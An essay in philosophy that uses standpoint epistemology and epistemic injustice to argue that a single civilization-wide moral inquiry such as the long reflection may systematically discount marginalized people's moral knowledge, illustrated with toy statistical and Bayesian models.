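# Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Injustice as Limits on Centralized Moral Inquiry

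## What is a civilization-wide moral inquiry, and why might it miss moral knowledge?

A civilization-wide moral inquiry is a proposed effort by humanity as a whole to work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices, such as whether to spread to other stars or redesign human biology. The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted since the late 2010s. Standpoint theory, which grew out of Marxist and feminist thought, holds that people's positions in society affect what they can know. Philosophers of epistemic injustice study the wrongs that people suffer as knowers, for instance when listeners disbelieve them out of prejudice. Together, these bodies of work suggest that a single inquiry for all of humanity could run in good faith for a very long time and still miss moral knowledge that people in marginalized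 positions have.

Proponents and critics of the long reflection have mostly argued about other things, and standpoint theorists were not writing about the far future. The objection is therefore an inference from reading the two literatures together.

### The long reflection

MacAskill starts from the fact that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. In a 2018 interview, quoted at length in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he pointed to Aristotle, who defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. People today are probably making mistakes as deep as that one. MacAskill proposes reducing the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then finding out what matters before settling the stars or steering civilization in any one direction. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilization lasts a billion years, that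 is like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

Other proposed lengths range from "centuries (or more)" to a million years, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*. The million-year figure comes from another of MacAskill's 2018 interviews.

Ord described the long reflection most fully in his book *The Precipice* (2020). It is the second of three phases in his strategy for humanity, after reaching safety from existential risk and before realizing humanity's potential. In a key passage quoted in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), he says the aim is a "final answer" to the question of what kind of future would be best. If reason cannot settle every dispute, the aim becomes the best conciliation between the remaining views.

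Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that many people would have other projects, but that anyone who wished could join a public conversation. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview, he said that this conversation must track the truth and reach a consensus that people could still accept in a thousand years, rather than a truce that reflects today's balance of power. He also said that the conversation had already begun, mainly among moral philosophers, authors and public intellectuals. Standpoint theorists would ask who is missing from that list.

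*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, January 2026) introduces viatopia, a waystation society that is well placed to reach an excellent future without having settled what that future is. MacAskill defines it precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with an even chance of the best feasible outcome, and otherwise a future worth nothing, would just qualify. The likely conditions he lists include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, open options, people with the ability and motivation to reflect on their values, and collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. The long reflection is one candidate for viatopia, and it might take little calendar time because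 superintelligent AI could do so much thinking so quickly.

Both proposals leave room for many moral views rather than putting one person in charge of the inquiry. MacAskill said in 2018 that humanity should avoid committing to one moral methodology in advance, and he has described viatopia as a state in which many moral points of view can flourish. His book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) recommends a "morally exploratory world", where different societies try different ways of living and the best ones win out through individual free choice. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists his proposed means as free speech, fairly free migration, and charter cities where people could try out new institutions. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his hope that the values guiding the future will be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory".

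This vision is decentralized, but it has gaps. Only people who are able to move can send a signal by migrating. An earlier post in the same series, Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), criticizes MacAskill for citing John Stuart Mill on social experiments without mentioning John Dewey or Elizabeth Anderson, two philosophers for whom moral learning depends heavily on the participation of the people affected.

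### Would it need a world government?

The best-known criticisms of the long reflection concern power, but not the power of some participants over others. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Felix Stocker argues that the plan gets its steps in the wrong order. Removing the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or a single state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but creating either one is the kind of momentous choice the reflection is supposed to examine first. Stocker also argues that if the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain enormously, some group will be tempted to break the truce, and waiting will look pointless because everyone expects somebody to break it. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the truce.

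The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by a different argument. Many small choices, correlated across people, add up within decades to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such drift for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought it would amount to world government. People would also get used to a static world of debate. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

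Ord answered the charge in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post in which the writer Wei Dai (2026) argues that humans are too flawed for extra thinking time to be the main remedy. Ord wrote that Hanson attacks a straw man, since the proposal would hold back only radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He wants the messy process of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion that brought moral improvement over thousands of years to continue, ideally for thousands more, without any formal structure.

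That seems a good reply to Hanson's picture of a frozen society. It is a weaker reply to Stocker, because somebody would still have to stop the first launch. Even the loosest version of the long reflection includes a few decisions that bind everyone.

### Four things that "centralized" can mean

An inquiry can be centralized in some respects and not in others. Four features matter most, and each can exist without the rest.

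| Feature | What everyone shares | An example without the other three |
|---|---|---|
| One agenda | The list of questions | Towns around the world debate the same topic on the same day, each in its own terms and by its own rules |
| One vocabulary | The concepts in which people state their claims | Rival political parties all talk of "rights" while disagreeing about what to discuss and how to argue |
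| One standard of argument | The test of what counts as a good reason | Mathematicians in unrelated fields choose their own problems and terms but accept the same idea of proof |
| One binding verdict | A decision that everyone must obey | States with different concerns and moral outlooks all accept a treaty banning a weapon |

Ord's public conversation has a common agenda (the best future for humanity) and a common standard (truth, or agreement that lasts), and it ends in a verdict on the irreversible steps. Billions of people who have to reach one answer will need summaries and translations, which push toward common terms even though nobody proposes a single vocabulary. The morally exploratory world gives up most of this shared structure, but MacAskill has suggested that it might need international rules to stop any one country from growing populous enough to dominate the others. Societies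 could live as they liked within those rules, which none could refuse on its own.

Each feature threatens marginalized people's knowledge in a different way. A single agenda may never include their question, and a single vocabulary may lack a word for what they want to report. A single standard of argument can rule out testimony or anger as evidence, and a binding verdict can close off the places where dissenters could have kept developing their case. Someone who worries about vocabulary may not object to a binding ban on, say, launching self-replicating probes.

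### Standpoint and epistemic injustice

A person's social location is their place in relations of power such as class, gender, race, caste or disability. A standpoint is a critical understanding of those relations, which a group achieves by reflecting together on experience from a social location. Being in that location does not automatically give someone the standpoint.

Suppose a cleaning company tells its staff their hours only two days ahead. Each cleaner knows that she cannot arrange childcare or take a second job. After months of comparing experiences on the bus home, several of them realize that the company has shifted the risk of uncertain demand onto the people least able to bear it. They now have something like a small-scale standpoint, and part of what they have understood is moral because it concerns who ought to bear a risk.

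Suppose some cleaners complain at a staff meeting about the hours they keep free in case of a shift. One manager dismisses them because he thinks cleaners always grumble. This is testimonial injustice, which occurs when a listener gives speakers less credibility than the evidence warrants because of a prejudice about who they are. A second manager believes them and tries to record the problem, but the company's forms only have categories for hours worked and hours off, and cleaners never had a say in those categories. This is hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when people cannot understand or communicate an important experience because others have kept their group from shaping the shared concepts. Believing the cleaners does not give the second manager the concept he needs to record their problem. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named both injustices in 2007.

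### The objection in premises

Applied to a forum the size of a civilization, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some moral knowledge depends on social location, so that people in marginalized positions have it, or can reach it more easily than others can.
2. When they bring this knowledge to a forum that more powerful people dominate, the listeners discount it or lack the concepts to interpret it.
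3. More time and better reasoning do not by themselves repair the loss.
4. Therefore a single civilization-wide forum errs in a predictable direction. It overlooks wrongs that fall on marginalized people and thinks too well of the arrangements that produce those wrongs.

Premise 1 depends on whether marginalized people know moral truths that others miss. It also leads to the harder case of beings that cannot testify at all. Premise 2 raises the questions of how a forum loses what marginalized people tell it and where new moral concepts come from. Researchers can measure part of this by recording who speaks and who is heeded in organized deliberation.

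The main historical test of premise 3 is the abolition of slavery, where moral error lasted for centuries among people who had ample time to think. The proposed remedies also test it: choosing participants with different standpoints, deferring to marginalized speakers, and "strong objectivity", the philosopher Sandra Harding's demand that inquirers examine their own social position as part of the evidence. Deliberation that AI systems summarize or moderate is another test, and much depends on whose moral concepts those systems use. The conclusion also depends on whether one public forum does worse than many separate ones, since splitting a forum will not help if the same prejudices operate everywhere.

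Premise 3 is the one that proponents of a long reflection have most reason to resist, because time and intelligence are what the proposal supplies. A toy model from statistics makes the issue plain. Let *n* people each estimate how bad some practice is, and let each estimate equal the truth plus a shared bias *b* plus a private error with variance σ². If the private errors average zero and are independent of one another, the expected squared error of the group's average is

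*b*² + σ²/*n*.

With 10 billion people and σ = 1, the second term is one ten-billionth. A shared bias of 0.1 still contributes 0.01, however many people join. Premise 3 is the claim that *b* does not shrink merely because the discussion goes on. It would shrink if the discussion kept exposing people to correction by those they had misjudged. A proponent can fairly answer that a good long reflection would do this, and MacAskill's list of things worth having on almost any moral view does include a greater ability to empathize.

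The model also affects how we should interpret agreement, because people who share a bias can converge on a moral view whether or not it is correct. MacAskill said in 2018 that he hoped well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, and that he would doubt there was one if they did not. *Reading List Preview* describes how convergence through shared bias might feel to the participants. After long reflection, they may decide that anyone who still disagrees has not reflected enough, and lose sympathy with them.

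The harm a modest bias would do depends on how much error a good future can tolerate. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. If he is right, even a small error could do serious harm if it is always in the same direction.

### What "moral knowledge" means here

Nothing so far requires a particular theory of what makes moral claims true. Moral realists believe in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. On that view, the cleaners know a fact about fairness, and a forum that ignores them is bad at finding such facts. Constructivists believe that moral claims are correct because a suitable procedure of reflection would yield them, so moral knowledge is knowledge of what the procedure yields, or of the experiences and reasons it has to consider. Ord's "final answer"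 allows for either view, since he describes it as the true answer or, failing that, the one an ideal process of reflection would converge on.

An exchange in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrates the difference. One commenter imagines someone who finds that 2 and 7 are factors of an enormous number, spends a century looking for more, reports the result, and then learns of another divisor. Even a method that the searcher fully endorses can lack a crucial piece of information. Another commenter, who is sympathetic to constructivism, replies that a number has its factors regardless of method, but for his kind of constructivist the output of the procedure is itself the goal, so there is nothing further to find.

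The reply does not solve the forum's problem. If the right procedure takes account of the experience of everyone affected, then a forum that disbelieved some of them, or lacked the concepts to understand what they said, did not carry out that procedure, and its verdict lacks the standing a constructivist would otherwise give it. The compromise that Ord would accept if disagreement proved permanent has a similar problem, because a bargain based on a false account of what some parties value is unlikely to be the best one available.

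The two forms of the objection have different weak points. A realist can accept that an imaginative manager might discover the unfairness without hearing from any cleaners, and so has to show that such discoveries are too rare to rely on. A constructivist who builds participation into the procedure avoids that problem, but has to say which procedure is right. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that slightly different reflection processes may end in fierce disagreement, even if they differ only in the order in which someone reads world history, Western philosophy and Eastern philosophy.

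## Do marginalized people know moral truths that others miss?

Standpoint theorists have argued since the 1970s over questions like whether an imaginative manager could discover on his own that the cleaners' schedule is unfair. A few have thought that he could not, however hard he tried. Others think that he could but probably won't. This second view is much easier to defend, and it is already a problem for relying on a single forum for moral inquiry.

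### From Hegel's slave to the "outsider within"

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel's account of a master and a slave. The slave becomes self-aware by struggling against the master and by doing physical work that changes the world. Hegel's readers concluded that oppression is better understood from the slave's position than from the master's. Marx and Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, applied this to the industrial working class, arguing that workers had a better starting point than owners for understanding capitalism.

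In 1983 the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock did the same for women, whose unpaid cleaning and caring make them deal with needs that other people can ignore. She quotes a novel in which a woman cleaning the toilet that three males use decides that such chores keep women saner than men. Hartsock was uncompromising about people at the top, writing that from some perspectives the real relations between people are not visible, "however well-intentioned one may be" (quoted in *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton 2024).

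In 1986, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described the "outsider within", a Black woman who moves inside a white-dominated world and has to learn how it looks to the people who run it, while keeping her own view of it. A domestic servant might know both that her employers saw her as the devoted "Mammy" of stereotype and that she was no such thing, while her employers might see only the stereotype.

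### Situation, advantage and achievement

Standpoint theorists now usually divide the view into separate theses, and many disputes come from confusing them. The *situated knowledge thesis* is the basic idea that social location affects what people know. In Terri Elliot's example, two people approach a building. One sees an entrance, but the other, who uses a wheelchair, sees a great stack of stairs and no ramp.

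Everyone has a social location, so this thesis alone doesn't imply that anyone has an advantage. The *epistemic advantage thesis*, which some philosophers call the inversion thesis, is that marginalized people are better placed than others to know some things, above all how their own marginalization works. The *achievement thesis* is that people have to work to gain a standpoint, as the cleaners on the bus did. The philosopher of science Alison Wylie argues that standpoint theory doesn't presuppose that marginalized people are automatically right, though critics often attribute this belief to standpoint theorists. She agrees that the belief is untenable.

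Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, defines "advantage" more exactly, borrowing from philosophers who study disagreement. Two friends work out a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they have equally good evidence and handle it equally well, they are epistemic peers. If one guessed without looking at the bill, the other has better evidence. If one has drunk too much wine, the other reasons better. Either difference is enough for an advantage, but only on the question at hand. A cleaner could have an advantage on the effects of short notice but not on the company's finances.

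Toole separates this from what she calls epistemic privilege, which comes with an achieved standpoint. Marginalization may be necessary for some of the advantages of a social location, though it never guarantees them. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for a privileged standpoint, which people achieve through consciousness-raising, by comparing experiences and looking for the pattern. Toole likens this to medical training, which lets a doctor infer high blood pressure from the same file that leads a patient to suspect panic attacks. Consciousness-raising likewise teaches people concepts that help them notice new evidence, and gives them practice in reasoning from it. A man who goes through it can achieve a feminist standpoint.

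The comparison is a little generous, because medical schools can learn that they are training bad doctors when patients fail to recover. Toole concedes that it is hard to specify what a standpoint is and who has achieved one. Without some independent check, a group could train itself to believe something false and feel as enlightened as a group that had learned the truth.

### Where an advantage could come from

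The most obvious source of such knowledge is experience. Disabled people, for example, have evidence about the limits of a building's design that other people lack. Tilton also reports the philosopher Quill Kukla's observation that people are more likely to hide bigotry when someone who is not its target is around. If so, a well-meaning bystander's evidence is skewed as well as scarce, and he could observe for decades without correcting the skew.

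Motive is a different kind of source. People who will suffer if they misread a situation have a reason to read it correctly, while those who benefit from the situation have a reason not to look. In his work on white ignorance, Charles Mills described white people as having "needed not to know". *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression* (Engelstad, 2025) examines José Medina's view that privilege tends to make people intellectually closed-minded, arrogant and lazy, while oppression tends to make them humble, curious and open-minded. Motive is perhaps the easiest of the sources for outsiders to acquire. For example, a manager who will lose his bonus if the cleaners quit has a good reason to find out why they are quitting.

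Marginalized people also have to understand two worlds. W. E. B. Du Bois used the term "double consciousness" for the experience of seeing oneself through other people's eyes as well as one's own. Māori people had to learn English to survive colonization, while the colonists could get by without learning Māori. But this understanding can be narrow. For example, a servant has to predict her employer's temper, but she can do that without knowing where his money comes from.

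The same one-way pattern affects who learns from whom. Suppose that 20 cleaners and 10 managers each make one independent observation of how a scheduling rule works, with error variance σ². The managers listen only to one another, while the cleaners have to listen to everybody. If each group averages what it hears, the expected squared error is σ²/10 for the managers and σ²/30 for the cleaners. The cleaners' error is a third as large, even though they are no cleverer and made no better observations. This advantage depends on hearing the managers. If the managers share their observations only with one another, the cleaners' error rises to σ²/20, and a group of more than 20 such managers would be more accurate than the cleaners.

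Emotion is the most disputed source. Alison Jaggar, another feminist philosopher, wrote about "outlaw emotions", which clash with what a person thinks she ought to feel. A woman may believe that a sexist compliment should flatter her but feel uneasy. The unease is a sign that she has missed something. Recent work is divided on whether she can learn anything from it that a careful observer could not.

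### Could everyone else find out anyway?

Lidal Dror, quoted in Larson's *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* (2026), distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the advantage thesis. In the weak version, marginalized people "tend to have" a better position to know how the marginalization that concerns them works. In the strong version, they have it because of their social location itself ("qua social location"). Dror accepts only the weak version. The tendency comes from evidence and motivation, which other people could in principle get too.

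Dror's test case is Jane, a white activist who knows practically everything about anti-Black oppression that one can learn without being Black. He thinks that also knowing how it feels would do little for her grasp of how American racism operates, because most claims about oppression concern how some people treat others unequally or restrict their freedom, and anyone can investigate those. He suggests that social scientists and historians are best placed to do so. The one exception he makes is that people who have felt hurt by something know that it was hurtful before anyone else does. Once they report the hurt, though, others can use it as evidence too.

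Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, reply that the feeling is part of the knowledge. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Goldie, someone works out from the temperature and the thickness of the ice that a frozen lake is dangerous, then slips and hears the ice crack. She already believed the lake was dangerous, but now she thinks of the danger with fear, and on Goldie's view this changes the content of her thought.

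They also imagine someone who has never experienced sexual harassment and has learned from other people's testimony that groping and catcalling are examples. He then encounters a look that lasts a moment too long, a remark about a woman's nice smile, and a senior woman's hand on a junior colleague's arm. He has to consider each one separately and perhaps add it to his list of examples, whereas people who have lived with harassment recognize the pattern as a whole. Jane could still work out mathematics for herself if mathematicians stopped sharing what they know, but if Black people stopped talking to her, she could not learn what they know through hard thinking or first-hand experience.

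This argument is more persuasive about speed and sensitivity than about what is possible in principle. People do learn to recognize patterns that no checklist captures in conditions they have never had, as good psychiatrists do with psychosis. Walter and Mossner also concede that the two positions hardly differ in practice, since critics of the strong version doubt that many people in dominant groups will make the effort to learn what marginalized people know.

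In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) argues more narrowly that only the victim of a wrong can fully understand the pain of fitting it into her own life story and going on as someone to whom it happened. Causing this pain is part of what makes the act wrong, so the victim understands something about the act as well as about her own feelings. Vanello says he is not arguing for overall epistemic privilege. A historian may know more than any survivor about the antisemitism that led to the Holocaust, but it would be implausible to replace a survivor's testimony with that knowledge.

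Vanello thinks Dror is wrong to treat feelings as inner sensations with only an accidental connection to their causes. Victims can do more than report that something hurt. By reflecting on what happened, they can work out which features of the event made it wrong, in terms that apply to other cases. A victim who could only report the hurt would be like a smoke alarm, which reliably goes off near a fire without any understanding of it. Reflecting in this way is a difficult skill, and some victims never manage it.

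This matters more for a moral inquiry than for a sociological one, because a forum deciding whether a practice is tolerable must judge how bad it is as well as how it works. Jane might describe the practice perfectly and still underestimate how bad it is. But Vanello accepts that listeners can take reasons from a victim's testimony and apply them to new cases. His argument gives a forum grounds for seeking out that testimony, without implying that nobody else can understand it.

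Tilton argues directly against the belief in that incapacity. She calls it the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis, which holds that dominant social positions put inescapable and important limits on what people can know about oppression they do not suffer. The thesis follows from two claims that she finds in the standpoint literature: only people in a marginalized location can achieve the corresponding standpoint, and anyone without that standpoint will miss things that matter. Tilton rejects the first claim.

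Tilton supports this by comparing two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 argument that rape was a means of social control was groundbreaking, but she also repeated the myth that Black men are especially prone to rape, as Angela Davis pointed out. Gerda Lerner, also white, had criticized the same myth in 1972, so Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake but cannot have made it inevitable. Tilton adds that the thesis is politically harmful because it lets comfortable people treat their ignorance as a sign of humility.

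The objection to a single forum is stronger on Tilton's view than on the view she attacks, that the powerful are incapable of understanding. Tilton, following Mills, thinks people actively maintain their ignorance because it suits them. If so, a longer inquiry also gives them more time to maintain it. If the powerful were incapable of understanding, no arrangement of forums could bring them to share the knowledge, and the choice between one forum and many would matter less.

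### Does the advantage reach beyond oppression?

So far the advantage covers knowledge of how oppression works and how bad it is. Dular (2023), in *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, goes much further, arguing that marginalized people have an advantage in moral knowledge overall, including knowledge of moral facts unrelated to systems of domination. She argues that moral knowledge requires four things marginalized people are more likely to have: access to evidence, the ability to tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, a sense of how much weight each deserves, and competence with moral concepts. The cleaners know how the schedule affects a family. They can probably also see that a colleague's bad grammar has no bearing on whether her complaint is fair, and judge how much a missed school pickup matters.

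The general conclusion follows only if these skills transfer from the situations where people learn them to quite different ones. That is doubtful if, as Boey (2022) argues in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference*, people typically become competent in one area of morality at a time, through experience of the world. Whatever skills Brownmiller had gained as a woman in a sexist society did not protect her from a racist myth, even though the subject was still rape. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists active in the 1970s, found similar gaps in the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist one. If the skills can fail to transfer between sexism and racism, it is hard to be confident that they will help people judge whether a larger population of less happy people is better than a smaller, happier one.

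Dular claims only that marginalized people are more likely to have the skills, so a few failures do not refute her. Sorting may well carry over to new questions better than the other skills, because someone whose interests officials have dismissed for years has had practice noticing when people dismiss an interest without giving a reason. Extending the claim looks reasonable for questions about risk, care, dependence and power, but is unproven elsewhere. Those questions make up a fair part of what a long reflection would discuss, such as who should bear the dangers of settling space or who gets to choose the traits of future people.

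### Whose view is the group's view?

Members of marginalized groups disagree with one another. Walter and Mossner accept that members may even disagree about whether a particular remark was a microaggression (a small everyday slight that reflects a wider prejudice). People can disagree and still have an advantage in knowledge, as doctors do, but their disagreement leaves a forum unsure which view to count as the group's.

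Liam Kofi Bright worries that the achievement thesis lets highly educated people decide in advance what the marginalized must think. On that approach, he writes, achieving a standpoint means coming to agree with "what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". In 2024 he proposed dropping the achievement requirement and defining a group's standpoint on a question as the view that would win a hypothetical majority vote in which all the affected, marginalized people took part. A leader would press that view on the group's behalf, rather like a good union representative.

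Milanovich replied in 2025 that Bright's method gives up what made a standpoint worth having. In a definition that Larson quotes, Milanovich calls a standpoint "a political analysis of a (set of) social location(s)". People learn some things by living in a social location, and others by asking how it has shaped their beliefs and why some kinds of knowledge count as authoritative while others get ignored. A vote records people's beliefs whether or not they have asked these questions. If most of a group has absorbed the prevailing story about why it is poor, Bright's method would count that story as the group's standpoint.

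Milanovich is right that the most popular view isn't always the most insightful. A vote can also repeat the forum's problem on a smaller scale, since a majority of women could outvote Black women about what sexism is like. But the danger Bright identifies is real, and an achievement thesis with no test of achievement makes it more likely. The vote would work better as a check on spokespeople than as a measure of what the group knows. A representative who says something that most of the group rejects should at least have to explain why.

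### What oppression does to knowers

A harder objection is that oppression can damage the knowledge it supposedly provides. People often form adaptive preferences, adjusting what they want to what they can get. In an example from the philosopher Paul Benson, a successful student devotes great effort to her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. If her desires are "deformed", the term used in the literature, her testimony about what is good for her seems unreliable too.

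In *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, Dular and Ward object to inferring from cases of internalized oppression that whole groups are incompetent. They argue that anyone who draws this inference needs evidence of how common the problem is. Behavior is weak evidence, because people can follow a norm without believing in it. A woman may leave her career to raise children simply because her husband earns more and the family needs somebody at home. Dular and Ward add that members of dominant groups are more likely to hold the oppressive norms. Some women may believe that women's value lies only in their appearance, but many more men believe this.

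Engelstad cites the psychologist John Jost, who reports that 40 or 50 percent of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit biases against their own group. For instance, poor people implicitly favor rich people, and dark-skinned Chileans implicitly favor lighter-skinned ones. Implicit tests do not show that half of all poor people think they deserve to be poor, but Engelstad also points to research in which surprisingly many marginalized people explicitly defend the status quo. Some are too exhausted or too frightened of losing family and friends to challenge it. Others find it comforting. For example, a survivor of sexual assault may blame herself because that is less painful than believing that someone could attack her at any time.

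Engelstad concludes that people can reliably gain the virtues Medina describes only through collective effort. If so, polling marginalized people one at a time would capture much of the damage done by oppression but miss much of the insight. People who had first had the chance to talk among themselves would have more to contribute.

The objection to a single forum can in any case survive quite a lot of damage. Suppose that people who do not suffer a wrong underrate its badness by *b* on average, and that those who do suffer it underrate it by *c*, because they have come to accept part of it. If the forum gives the sufferers' judgments a weight *w* between 0 and 1, its collective judgment is too low by

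*wc* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

If victims underrate the wrong by *c* = 0.2 and everyone else underrates it by *b* = 0.4, raising the victims' weight from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the error from 0.38 to 0.30. Giving victims more weight helps as long as *c* is smaller than *b*, so internalized oppression would defeat the argument only where victims underrate the wrong at least as much as everyone else does.

### The least that the objection needs

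A modest view could drop the claim that marginalized people have an epistemic advantage. Jeong (2024) separates two arguments for including subordinated people in science. The epistemic diversity thesis is that socially varied inquirers bring varied ideas, which help science progress. The epistemic advantage thesis is that subjugation itself improves people's capacity for inquiry.

Diversity alone is too weak for the purpose. It gives a forum no more reason to regret the absence of cleaners than the absence of yacht owners. It suggests that a narrow forum will make mistakes, but not that the mistakes will favor arrangements that hurt the people left out. For that, the missing evidence has to be found disproportionately among people with little power. A sufficient claim would be this:

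> People in certain marginalized social positions are more likely than others to have evidence relevant to some of the moral questions a civilization-wide inquiry would have to settle. Most other people will not get that evidence unless people in those positions tell them.

Dror and Tilton could both accept this claim, and so could Walter and Mossner, who hold a stronger view. It does not require marginalized people to be right about everything, or even to agree, and it does not make identity important for its own sake. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, suggests that social location can stand in for sources of advantage that nobody can observe directly. A forum that already knew who had the evidence could ignore social location and consult those people directly.

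The claim would be false if others regularly got the evidence in other ways. A forum could send out investigators, and Dror's historians and social scientists would be good at this, but somebody, most likely a cleaner in the cleaning company's case, has to tell them what to look for.

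## How does a forum lose what marginalized people tell it?

An investigator who asks a cleaner what is wrong with the schedule may still not learn the answer. She may doubt the cleaner's word, or believe all of it but misclassify the complaint. The cleaner may also have decided beforehand to say something safer. Philosophers name these failures separately, and the differences matter to anyone planning a very long inquiry because extra time fixes only some of them.

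### Disbelief

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book on epistemic injustice, Fricker (2007) starts with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion, telling her that there is female intuition, "and then there are facts". He may well mean it kindly. Fricker argues that stereotypes can influence a listener's sense of who is credible even when he doesn't consciously believe them.

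Fricker asks hearers to match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Failing to do so is not always an injustice. In one of her examples, an ethicist gives too little weight to a man's opinion on ethics because she honestly mistakes him for a medic. A forum loses information through both innocent mistakes and prejudice, but prejudice affects the same people in one conversation after another, whereas innocent mistakes affect all sorts of people.

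Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a Black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty. His honesty even hurts him. When the prosecutor asks why he did Ewell's chores for free, he says he felt sorry for her, and the jurors cannot forgive a Black man for pitying a white woman.

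Fricker thinks that giving someone too much credibility rarely counts as testimonial injustice, partly because credibility isn't scarce the way money is. That is less obvious in a forum, where accounts compete. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy*, a Bayesian analysis, concludes that whether credibility is scarce depends on which of two notions of credibility people have in mind. A forum that rates each source on its own reliability can rate everyone highly at once. But if it takes a weighted average of opinions, the weights have to add up to one, so giving the managers too much weight leaves less for the cleaners.

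### Silence

A forum can lose testimony before anyone has a chance to disbelieve it, sometimes because nobody asks for it. The philosopher Kristie Dotson describes two other ways this happens in *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011). In *testimonial quieting*, the audience does not recognize the speaker as someone who could know anything, so her words have no effect. In *testimonial smothering*, the speaker limits her testimony to what she thinks the audience can understand. For example, a cleaner might tell an investigator only that the hours are "a bit awkward". Warman argues in *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* that patients who have suffered domestic abuse are vulnerable to smothering when they talk to clinicians, who might be able to help them.

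Smothering is especially misleading because silence looks like contentment. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the schedule harms the staff. She expects to hear a complaint with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. When nobody complains, her estimate should fall to about 2 percent. Her reasoning is valid, but the 0.8 is too high because cleaners speak less freely than she assumes.

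People can also speak and be believed without participating fully. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, distinguishes informants from inquirers. An informant answers other people's questions, while an inquirer also asks questions, proposes explanations and assesses what others say. Medina sees nothing wrong with treating someone as an informant, as long as the roles can be reversed. Cleaners who fill in a staff survey are only informants. The organizers of a civilization-wide forum could survey billions of people this way and never learn about a problem they had not thought to ask about.

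### What prejudice does to evidence

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much disbelief costs. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that the speaker would make it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would make it if the claim were false. Someone who follows Bayes' rule starts with the odds she gives the claim beforehand and multiplies them by the ratio for each independent report:

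posterior odds = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ.

Suppose a listener initially assigns a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that a practice seriously wrongs the people subject to it. Three independent witnesses then report that it does, and each report deserves a likelihood ratio of 9. If the listener gives them that weight, the odds become 729 to 9, or 81 to 1, and the probability rises to about 0.99. A prejudiced listener who starts from the same odds but gives each report a ratio of only 1.5 ends up with odds of 3.375 to 9 and a probability of about 0.27. Both listeners heard the same testimony and followed Bayes' rule, but only the first now thinks the claim is probably true.

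If witnesses are equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, a ratio of 9 means treating them as right 90 percent of the time, and a ratio of 1.5 means 60 percent. A listener who uses the lower ratio might not notice it as prejudice.

| Likelihood ratio the listener uses | How often she takes each witness to be right | Belief after 3 witnesses | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
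| 9 | 90% | 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.27 | 0.87 | over 0.99 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A proponent of the long reflection can take some comfort from the second row, because mild prejudice slows learning without stopping it. Seventeen witnesses can persuade a mildly prejudiced listener as much as three would persuade an unprejudiced one. But the witnesses have to be independent, and a small group may not have 17 of them. Independence is also an awkward requirement for standpoint theorists, because the cleaners on the bus understood their situation by comparing experiences, and a skeptic can say that they influenced one another. If she counts three of their reports as one, her belief stops at 0.5 even if she gives that report its full ratio of 9. That would be going too far, since each cleaner has her own missed school pickups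 to describe, but the skeptic's worry has some basis.

The third row is testimonial quieting, which no number of witnesses can change. In the last row, testimony backfires, as Robinson's did. For example, if a manager thinks that cleaners complain most when they are treated well, every complaint will reassure him further.

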